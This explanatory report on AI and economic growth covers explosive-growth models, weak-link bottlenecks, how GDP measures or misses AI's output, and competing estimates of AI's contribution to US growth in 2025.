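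If AI automated research but production still needed people, the long-run effect could be much smaller. Using the same estimate of how hard ideas are to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology's growth rate would rise from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. There could still be a burst of progress first. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as efficient as a brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might speed up the development of machines that can do everything else.

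Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They report that Davidson, in 2021, tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate also allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives, so the gap between the two is larger than it looks. Trammell and Korinek give no odds. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if gross world product exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent within a year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster would not qualify.

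They examine nine objections and find none decisive. Regulation is among the more credible, but they think it would hold growth down only with lasting global coordination. Limited natural resources would slow growth somewhat, but these resources account for less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

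### Weak links

The argument depends on machines replacing people in essentially all work. If they can replace people in only 90 percent of it, the remaining 10 percent, which economists call weak links, may limit total output. Similarly, the failure of a rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

Computing is a less dramatic example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Chad Jones as saying that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Over that half-century, the US economy kept growing at about its usual rate.

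The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. If wᵢ is the weight of task i and yᵢ is how much of it gets done, total output is

Y = (w₁y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + wₙyₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is below one, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (w₁/y₁ + … + wₙ/yₙ).

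Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over ten equally weighted tasks, and each yᵢ starts at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then makes nine of the tasks unlimited. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves 0.1/1, and output rises to 10. This assumes the ten workers on the last task continue as before and the other 90 do nothing. If the 90 join them, ten times as much of the last task gets done, the sum falls to 0.1/10, and output rises to 100.

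The growth rate during the tenfold or hundredfold increase depends on how long the increase takes. Over 30 years, the tenfold increase is about 8 percent a year and the hundredfold increase about 17 percent, both below Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30 percent. If AI took over the same nine tasks in ten years, the rates would be 26 and 58 percent. In either case, the boom ends once AI can do an unlimited amount of the nine tasks, and from then on the economy grows only as fast as people improve at the tenth.

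The results are also very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output if freed workers stay idle | Yearly growth over 30 years | Output if they move to the last task | Yearly growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 2% | 18 times | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 3% | 27 times | 12% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 8% | 100 times | 17% |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 26% | 10,000 times | 36% |

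Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks for an economy with advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as an upper limit because firms can also hand whole tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution look easier than it is between tasks. They also cite the fall in the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power soared. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise that share.

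A barber takes about as long to cut hair as in 1950 but has to earn a modern wage, so haircuts have become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Whenever some work resists automation, it takes up more of total spending as automated work gets cheaper, which slows average growth.

In the worked example, the last task's share of spending rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. AI does nine-tenths of the tasks but brings in almost no revenue, because its output is practically free. The economy could then be 100 times larger and still fail a test based on AI companies' revenue. It would also fail a test based on a falling labour share, since nearly all income would go to people doing the last task.

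### How long the last tasks might take

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation had contributed to past growth. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. They combined official US data on output, capital and labour with results from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about 81 percent in 2023.

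They then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on another task, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, while people would have kept doing the rest at nearly the same speed.

In the calculation, a firm replaces a worker when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

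The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen without automation. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the estimated advantage of machines over people in yearly improvement drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and most of the paper's explanation no longer holds. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

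To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which AI automates research as well as production, so that automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines across the economy keep improving at their past rate, US growth in the model rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, nothing in this second case stops the acceleration, and income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

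Even the slow version eventually predicts very fast growth. When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it, the long-run growth rate is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. With population growth of 1 percent and their value of 0.95 for Φ, this comes to 19 percent a year, though the economy takes well over a century to get there. With a Φ of 0.90 it would be 9 percent. If Φ is above 1, growth has no ceiling. Small errors in measuring the past therefore make an enormous difference to the long-run forecast, though less to the next few decades.

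Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier draft in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, but firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. It also has no separate process by which AI improves AI. Coey doubts that data from the past 40 years or more can capture what people have learned about AI in the last few years, and suggests adding digital workers that accumulate through investment.

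The point about bottlenecks seems the strongest. By Jones and Tonetti's own logic, most of the economy's income ends up going to the last tasks left to automate, so whoever automated them would earn a fortune. Digital workers would help less if AI could not do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't appear to have replied directly. Their draft of 29 March, released 18 days after Coey's essay, includes the faster set of assumptions, which was missing from slides Jones presented in February. The draft still has a single stock of ideas.

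Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people at any such task that growth requires by about 2030, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, with an elasticity of 0.2, reaches 13 percent by then in its fastest case. Bayesian Investor accepts their model but argues that the elasticity stops mattering once robots can do the remaining human work. On this view, the growth forecasts differ mostly because of disagreement about when robots will be able to do that work.

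### Three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's research institute has published a model with a much shorter horizon. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe three possible paths for the US economy to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the model, the elasticity is 0.5 and AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which employs about 62 percent of workers.

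| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth in the same year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work and more than doubles productivity in that work. Almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Growth is below Cotra's threshold, but TFP grows about seven times as fast as it would without AI, which passes the test of three to five times that Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed. In the substantial scenario, the economy passes neither test, although it grows faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom.

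Very little of this growth comes from research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues think their model probably understates the effect, because it doesn't let better research lead to further automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. The results also depend on the choice of elasticity, and they note that some published estimates are above one, where weak links would no longer limit output.

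Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, and say this fits either the modest scenario or the very beginning of a more extreme one.

### What growth could reveal about ability

World economic growth of more than 20 percent a year for decades would be strong evidence that machines could do nearly all the work growth depends on. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, even unlimited ability at 90 percent of tasks could not sustain that rate for 30 years. A few years of very fast growth would be weaker evidence, because rapid automation of part of the economy could produce them.

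Fast growth would be weaker evidence of how intelligent the machines were. Machines that build more machines need only be cheap and able to do ordinary work to produce fast growth. A world full of competent robots could therefore pass a growth test without any system that makes scientific discoveries.

Slow growth reveals much less about what AI can do. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's ability and use affect GDP only through their product. If the gain on each task were equal, AI that could do 30 percent of all work and was used for all of that 30 percent would raise GDP by the same amount as AI that could do 60 percent and was used for half of that 60 percent, so GDP alone can't distinguish the two. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever.

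Full adoption wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because AI can be extraordinarily good at work that makes up little of the economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited productivity in all the tasks software now performs would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, roughly one year's ordinary growth. They find that unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. That calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human work and capital stayed the same, GDP would rise by about 48 percent.

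Some dangers could also arrive well before fast growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI may speed up its risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. AI that was superhuman at software engineering might add little to GDP while most other work still needed people, but it could help someone hack the financial system.

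## What GDP leaves out and how it is built

Growth could also stay slow after AI had learned to do nearly everything because of how statisticians calculate real GDP. They might lack data on much of what AI produces, which better surveys and price indexes could in principle fix. But even with perfect data, they might still report slow growth, because real GDP growth is an average across products, weighted by what people spend on each one. That average can stay low while the economy's capacity to produce things grows extremely fast.

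### What official figures miss

Statisticians mostly value a product at the price people pay for it, so a free service adds little to recorded consumption, however useful it is. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. About 96 percent of users were therefore not on that plan. If a subscriber paying $20 a month switched to an equally good free chatbot, recorded spending would fall by $240 a year, although the subscriber would be better off.

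Quality improvements are also hard to record. When a product gets better at the same price, statisticians are supposed to count the improvement as extra output. They can do this fairly well for cars, whose features are easy to list, but not for medical care, where they often measure output by cost or revenue. If AI helps doctors catch more cancers at the same cost, the official output of hospitals may not change. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide, so an agency that used AI to process the same claims with half the staff could appear to produce less.

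GDP also leaves out some investment, including the staff training and new procedures behind the productivity J-curve. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset. But it recommends valuing data at their production cost, which may differ greatly from their value to someone training a model.

GDP does not count work that people do for themselves at home. Suppose a family stops paying an accountant $300 a year and does its tax return with a chatbot it already has. GDP falls by $300 at first, even though the family has the same tax return and more money. GDP recovers once the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause many cases where measured output falls while people become better off, though they think wider effects may eventually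 raise total output.

GDP can miss even ordinary business income. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures had understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there but has other firms make them. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. The US national accounts also have no line for AI's total contribution, according to Highfill and Samuels in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*.

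### Asking people what free AI is worth

The GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits) aims to fill the gap that free services leave in GDP by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of a month's access.

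In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 12 months and about 115 million adult users gives $172 billion a year, far more than the $14.2 billion they cite for worldwide consumer revenue from such tools in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent from $116 billion a year earlier. All the growth since March came from new users, as the average value fell slightly.

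A minority of users account for most of this value. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused $500. The calculation caps the value of access for that 12 percent at $500. If they had all required $1,000, the average would rise by $60 a month and the total to about $255 billion. The offers were hypothetical, and people may turn down imaginary money that they would accept in cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that such a bias would affect every survey, so the change over time is more reliable than the level.

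US GDP is more than $30 trillion a year, so adding the whole $67 billion increase in consumer surplus to GDP would have raised growth over the year by only about 0.2 percentage points.

### A price index for AI

Treating better AI as more AI leads to a much larger adjustment. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how much AI the United States produces, starting from the electricity that data centres use. They used this and the mix of chips in the data centres to work out how many hours each type of chip had run, then multiplied the hours by rental prices. This gave them an estimate of spending on AI computing, including computing that companies do on their own chips.

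| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in physical computing | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Physical computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more for the same money. The figures in the last row are much larger because they also adjust for better models. Korinek and McKelvey lacked good data on how the computing was divided, so they assumed that half went to answering users' requests and half to research and training.

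For the half that answers requests, they used weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by 97 percent a year, to about a thirty-fifth. Answers also grew longer by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent, to about a sixteenth. Spending grew by a factor of about 2.4, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so output grew roughly 39-fold.

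The training figure uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in physical computing, this gives a roughly ninefold increase in training output. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, and a 24-fold increase is growth of about 2,300 percent.

Official growth figures show almost nothing of this. The price of AI at a given quality has fallen nearly as fast as output has risen, so spending has grown much more slowly. Much AI is also an intermediate good, which one firm buys to make something else. Suppose a law firm buys $100 of AI and sells $1,000 of legal advice. GDP includes the $1,000, which already includes the cost of the AI. If statisticians decide that the $100 bought 16 times as much AI as a year earlier, they will record more output for the AI company and more inputs for the law firm. Total real GDP will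 rise only if the law firm's clients get more or better advice.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products, they would have boosted real GDP by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They call this an upper bound. They also warn that their method assumes AI companies' profit margins stay about the same, and that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. For example, someone who uses a very powerful model to write a birthday message gets little from its extra ability.

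Conversable Economist similarly objects that more speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which adds the mark-up on AI services to this production and subtracts inputs such as electricity. It was about $250 billion in 2025, but $31 trillion when they scaled its quality-adjusted growth to 2023 dollars. That is about the size of the US economy, and nobody would have paid anything like it for what AI did in 2025. The growth rate of over 2,000 percent is better evidence of growth in the supply of AI than of growth in its usefulness.

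### Could bad measurement hide explosive growth?

Economists had a similar argument about smartphones and the internet. US labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly a measurement error, because people were getting so much from products that cost them little. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated that to explain the slowdown, GDP would have to be missing about $2.7 trillion of output a year by 2015, which was 15 percent of GDP or $8,400 per person.

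Syverson found several reasons to doubt that $2.7 trillion of output was missing from the statistics. Most estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access were below $150 billion a year. The largest, which valued people's leisure time very generously, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing output. If the digital industries had produced all of the missing output, their real output would have had to grow about six times as much as the recorded 64 percent. Productivity growth had also slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how many households had broadband. Syverson considered none of these findings decisive alone, but together they make it unlikely that measurement error caused most of the slowdown.

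The error would have to be far larger for official figures to miss explosive growth. If the economy grew by 30 percent in a year and official figures showed 3 percent, statisticians would have missed output equal to 26 percent of recorded GDP. In an economy of $30 trillion, that is almost $8 trillion in one year, whereas the missing output in Syverson's calculation built up over 11 years. After five years of such errors, true output would be 3.2 times the official figure.

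None of the known gaps is nearly that large. The past year's increase in consumer surplus from generative AI is less than 1 percent of that $8 trillion. Even Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 points is about a seventh of the 27-point difference between 3 and 30 percent growth. A boom of that size would also show up in electricity use, freight and construction, unless nearly all of it were digital services.

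Smaller errors could still determine whether AI passes a lower threshold. Tripling TFP growth would add only about 2 percentage points a year, and an error as large as the one Epoch AI thinks possible by 2028 could hide most or all of that increase.

Korinek and McKelvey accept Syverson's conclusion about the past and do not claim that errors in measuring AI have moved the headline figures much so far. They think the future may be different because people's time and attention limited how useful earlier digital products could be, while AI might replace human labour altogether. But they expect that once AI competes with human workers, its price will fall more slowly and its growth will feed more directly into GDP, which would make AI's effect easier to see as it grew.

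### How real growth is averaged

Perfect records of every product would still leave statisticians with the problem of combining them, since they cannot add tonnes of steel to haircuts. They take the growth in the quantity of each product, g, and weight it by the product's share of total spending, s:

real growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ.

If food takes 80 percent of spending and grows by 1 percent, while phones take 20 percent and grow by 10 percent, real growth is 0.8 + 2, or 2.8 percent. The shares change over time, so statisticians keep updating them and link the yearly growth rates, a method called chain-weighting.

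*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) uses a hypothetical economy to show that this average can fall even after machines have taken over all production. At first the economy makes only one good, and output grows by 2 percent a year. In year 0, when each person has 1 unit of the good, a new technology automates all production and makes a second good possible.

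People's satisfaction in the example is ln(x₁) + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts they have of good 1 and good 2. An extra unit of good 1 adds 1/x₁, which shrinks as people have more of that good, while an extra unit of good 2 always adds 1.

For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, and the two goods cost the same. Nobody buys more than 1 unit of good 1, because after that good 2 adds more satisfaction for the same money. By year 14, people can afford about 67 units in all, so they buy 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

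After year 14, productivity in good 1 doubles every year and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the amount of good 1 doubles, its price halves relative to good 2, so people always spend 1/67 of their money on it. Real growth is therefore

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5%.

| Period | Good 1 | Good 2 | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Grows by 2% a year | Does not exist | 2% |
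| Years 0 to 14 | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | 30% |
| After year 14 | Doubles every year | Stays at 66 units | 1.5% |

The economy ends up growing more slowly than before automation. Ten years later, people have about 1,000 times as much of good 1, but real GDP has risen by only 16 percent. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 100 percent a year in this last period, but people would have been worse off.

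The slow growth is a decent guide to how much people gain in those ten years, since the extra units of good 1 add only about 7 to a satisfaction level of 66. But it is a very poor guide to how fast production is improving. That matters because, as Trammell points out, some forecasters use growth as a proxy for AI's power to upset the balance between countries or threaten human survival.

### Riedel's objection

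In the comments on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel argued that this was still basically Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-growing products take up a growing share of total spending. Riedel showed that the same slowdown occurs if good 2 has always been available and productivity in good 1 grows faster. People's tastes then cause the slowdown, without any need for automation or invention. On this view, the past is a reasonable guide to growth under AI, because there is no special reason for tastes to start slowing growth just when automation arrives. Riedel expects AGI to bring rapid growth as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

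Trammell was happy to call the effect Baumol's, but in his example machines can make everything. People who use Baumol's effect to argue that AI won't speed up growth much usually assume that some important product, such as handmade crafts, will always need human workers. Critics can reply that few such products matter much, but that reply doesn't apply to Trammell's example. He also thought it would be no coincidence if new products appeared as old ones were automated, since the technology that automates the old ones may also make the new ones possible.

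Riedel was not fully persuaded, and struggled to think of a product that people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time. Trammell added "new goods" to the title and said he was arguing only that the effect was possible. He would be surprised if it outweighed the direct boost from automation on its own, and noted that new goods could equally speed up growth if they grew faster than average.

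Riedel seems right about the mechanism. But whatever economists call it, it can keep even a fully automated economy from passing a growth test.

### Preferences and the path taken

Trammell later made a more general argument in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026). He explains that the weighted average is a sound measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and if doubling someone's budget would make them buy exactly twice as much of everything. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Under these conditions, higher real GDP always means that people are better off, and the order in which products improve makes no difference. But real people don't behave this way. A billionaire, for example, spends a much smaller share of their budget on food than someone who is starving.

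Without those conditions, GDP can depend on an economy's history as well as what it produces now. Trammell imagines an economy where food output grows by 5 percent a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1 percent a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that quartets take half of all spending for 20 years. Real growth is then 3 percent a year, and GDP rises to 1.8 times its starting level. Without quartets it would have risen to 2.65 times that level, with the same amount of food. If the quartets then disappear, GDP can only fall, so two economies that produce the same amount of food and nothing else can have very different real GDP.

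People in countries with higher GDP generally live better, and GDP has risen along with living standards over the long run. Trammell accepts both points but argues that they are little help in judging which of several possible futures would be better. Suppose that each new good grows more slowly than the ones before it, so that an economy that has invented n goods grows by 5/n percent a year. An economy that stops at one good grows by 5 percent a year, and one that goes on to invent five grows by 1 percent, even though its people are better off. Within either future, richer countries still have higher GDP, so comparing countries would not reveal that growth is faster in the worse future.

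In reality, output of new goods might grow more slowly, because researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, or because firms learn by making things and at first make new products only in small numbers. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as online copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. By then, people spend nothing on it and have moved on to newer goods that are still scarce, such as newer books. Production of each good explodes in turn, but real GDP growth never changes.

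Steady GDP growth can also look more impressive than the changes behind it. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) models long-run growth with a constant number of new goods in each period, instead of the usual exponential rise in quantity, quality or variety. For example, suppose one new product at a time accounts for 5 percent of spending, and its quantity grows by 40 percent a year for ten years, until the next one replaces it. If the quantity of everything else stays the same, real GDP grows by 2 percent a year. After a century, GDP is about seven times as large, although people have gained only ten new products.

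Better surveys would not solve this problem. In principle, GDP-B could correctly value a free product when it first appears, but statisticians would still have to combine that value with those of all other products. Using the prices of a fixed year would remove the path dependence but create worse distortions. Trammell notes that if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would explode, even though people would have gained only free juice.

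Living standards can also be estimated without adding up products. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer them from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, reasoning that people pay more to stay alive when life is better. By this measure, the value of an American's lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with about a doubling on conventional calculations. But the result is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one they used, the value has instead fallen by more than half.

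Trammell still thinks that self-replicating robots could make growth extremely fast. But he gives even odds that growth will never exceed about ten times today's rate, roughly Cotra's threshold. Most of that probability comes from a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold growth back. The remaining one-in-six chance is that machines will be able to do everything and growth will still never pass that level.

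## Deciding whether AI caused an economic change

When a statistic crosses a threshold, something other than AI may have moved it. Many forecasting questions try to rule this out with the words "due to AI". Nobody can resolve such a question without estimating what would have happened in a world without AI, because the effect of AI on growth is

growth with AI − growth without AI,

and statisticians can measure only the first of these. If the economy grew by 4.3 percent and would have grown by 3.8 percent without AI, AI added half a point. If it would have grown by only 2.3 percent, AI added two points. The official figure is 4.3 percent in both cases.

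The "world without AI" also needs a definition. It might be a world in which chatbots never appeared, or one in which AI stopped improving last year. In the first world, the companies that now build data centres would have invested some of their money elsewhere, builders would have worked on other projects, and the Federal Reserve might have set different interest rates. Economists who make different assumptions about the world without AI can get different answers from the same data.

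### Other causes that move the same figures

A confounder is another cause that changes the same statistic and can be mistaken for the effect of AI. In the United States, several appeared around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, which discourages hiring. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. That made programmers more expensive to employ just as AI was getting better at programming. Any of these could have reduced the number of programming jobs even if AI had no effect.

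Other confounders can hide an effect of AI. In EconoFact's *The U.S. Economy Still the Envy of the World* (2025), the economist Mark Zandi blamed tariffs and immigration policy for weaker growth. Gita Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, told GZERO Media (2026) that the boost from AI investment and the drag from tariffs were "almost equivalent". If she is right, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and US growth looked about as ordinary as it would have without them.

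Tariffs also distort the timing of growth. Businesses rushed to import goods before the 2025 tariffs took effect. According to Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025), net exports took almost 5 percentage points off annualised growth in the first quarter and added almost 5 in the second. Anyone looking at only one quarter could have attributed a large swing to the wrong cause.

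Population ageing affects growth more slowly. As more people retire, output grows more slowly at any given rate of productivity growth, and firms that can't find workers have more reason to buy labour-saving equipment. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes an argument by Richmond Fed economists that productivity depends more on the mix of ages in the workforce than on new technology. If they are right, productivity growth could rise as today's young workers reach 35 to 44, and a forecaster might easily credit AI by mistake.

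The AI investment boom can also confound a question meant to test whether AI is making the economy more productive, because spending on building data centres can raise growth before anyone uses them.

### How much AI added to US growth in 2025

The US economy grew by about 2.1 percent in 2025, according to Fox Business' *US economic growth bounces back*. Economists disagree widely about how much of this growth came from AI, even though nearly all of them used the same national accounts.

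| Estimate | Period in 2025 | What it counts | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half | Investment in information processing equipment and software | 92% of growth, or about 1.5 points |
| Hannah Rubinton and Bontu Ankit Patro, St. Louis Fed | First nine months | Four categories of investment | 39% of growth, or about 1 point |
| Three economists at the Bank of Italy | First three quarters | Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
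| Morningstar, an investment research firm | Whole year | AI investment, including buildings and AI services | 0.4 points |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | Whole year | AI investment, after allowing for imports | "Basically zero" |

Most of the gap comes from imports. Suppose a company in Virginia buys a server for $100, of which $80 goes to factories in Taiwan and Mexico. Investment rises by $100. GDP is meant to measure domestic production, so statisticians subtract the $80 of imports, and GDP rises by $20. AI's contribution is $100 in a gross count and $20 in a net count. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure included, and doesn't mean that the imports make the country poorer.

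Furman's figure is a gross count, and it also covers more than AI. Gizmodo quotes it as the share of growth that came from information processing equipment and software, which includes ordinary office computers and accounting programs. Wells's later article describes it as the share that came from "AI investments".

The St. Louis Fed's figure is also a gross count. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026) measures the contribution of investment in AI-related categories, which Wells lists as information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. Gizmodo says the 39 percent covers the third quarter alone, but the post's abstract refers to the first nine months, which fits much better with how slowly technology investment grew in the third quarter.

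In the Bank of Italy paper *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. They put the net contribution over nine months at around 20 percent of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures imply a share closer to 15 percent. When they measured technology industries' income instead of investment, the share was about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year. That method also counts sales of computing services from existing data centres, but it includes a good deal of technology unrelated to AI.

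Hatzius, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, gave his "basically zero" estimate in an interview for the Atlantic Council's *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026). His reason, as quoted by Futurism, was that "most AI equipment is imported". Goldman's more exact figures are slightly above zero. In September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), its analysts calculated that AI had added about 0.1 percentage points a year to measured growth since 2022 and about 0.3 points to what they called true growth. A year later, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) still put the net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 points.

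Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* objects that the zero estimate omits data centre buildings and equipment other than computers, as well as spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Including these raises the estimate to 0.4 points. Morningstar thinks the true figure is 0.6 because official statistics undercount investment in computing equipment.

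Expressing AI's contribution as a share of growth makes the dispute look larger than it is. Growth averaged about 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025 and about 2.5 percent over the first nine months, so a contribution of 1 percentage point is 62 percent of growth over the first period and 40 percent over the second. In the first quarter, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent, so AI's "share of growth" that quarter has no sensible meaning. A question about AI's contribution should therefore be framed in percentage points.

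Economists who all subtract imports can still disagree about whether AI raised growth. Staff at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). TD Securities, an investment bank quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, thought that AI had lowered growth that quarter by about 0.6 points. Both started from nearly the same investment figure, but the Fed staff subtracted 0.61 points for imports of computers and their parts, while TD subtracted 1.3 for AI-related imports, including semiconductors. The answer to whether AI raised growth that quarter therefore depends on which imports economists subtract.

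In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Fed staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) had to infer AI investment from broader categories because the US accounts have no line for AI. Amazon spends the most of the technology firms they track, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is for warehouses and delivery. One way to estimate AI investment is to extend the pre-2023 trend in computer investment and attribute everything above it to AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable each year, because other developments also push investment away from the old trend.

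### Spending on AI and productivity from AI

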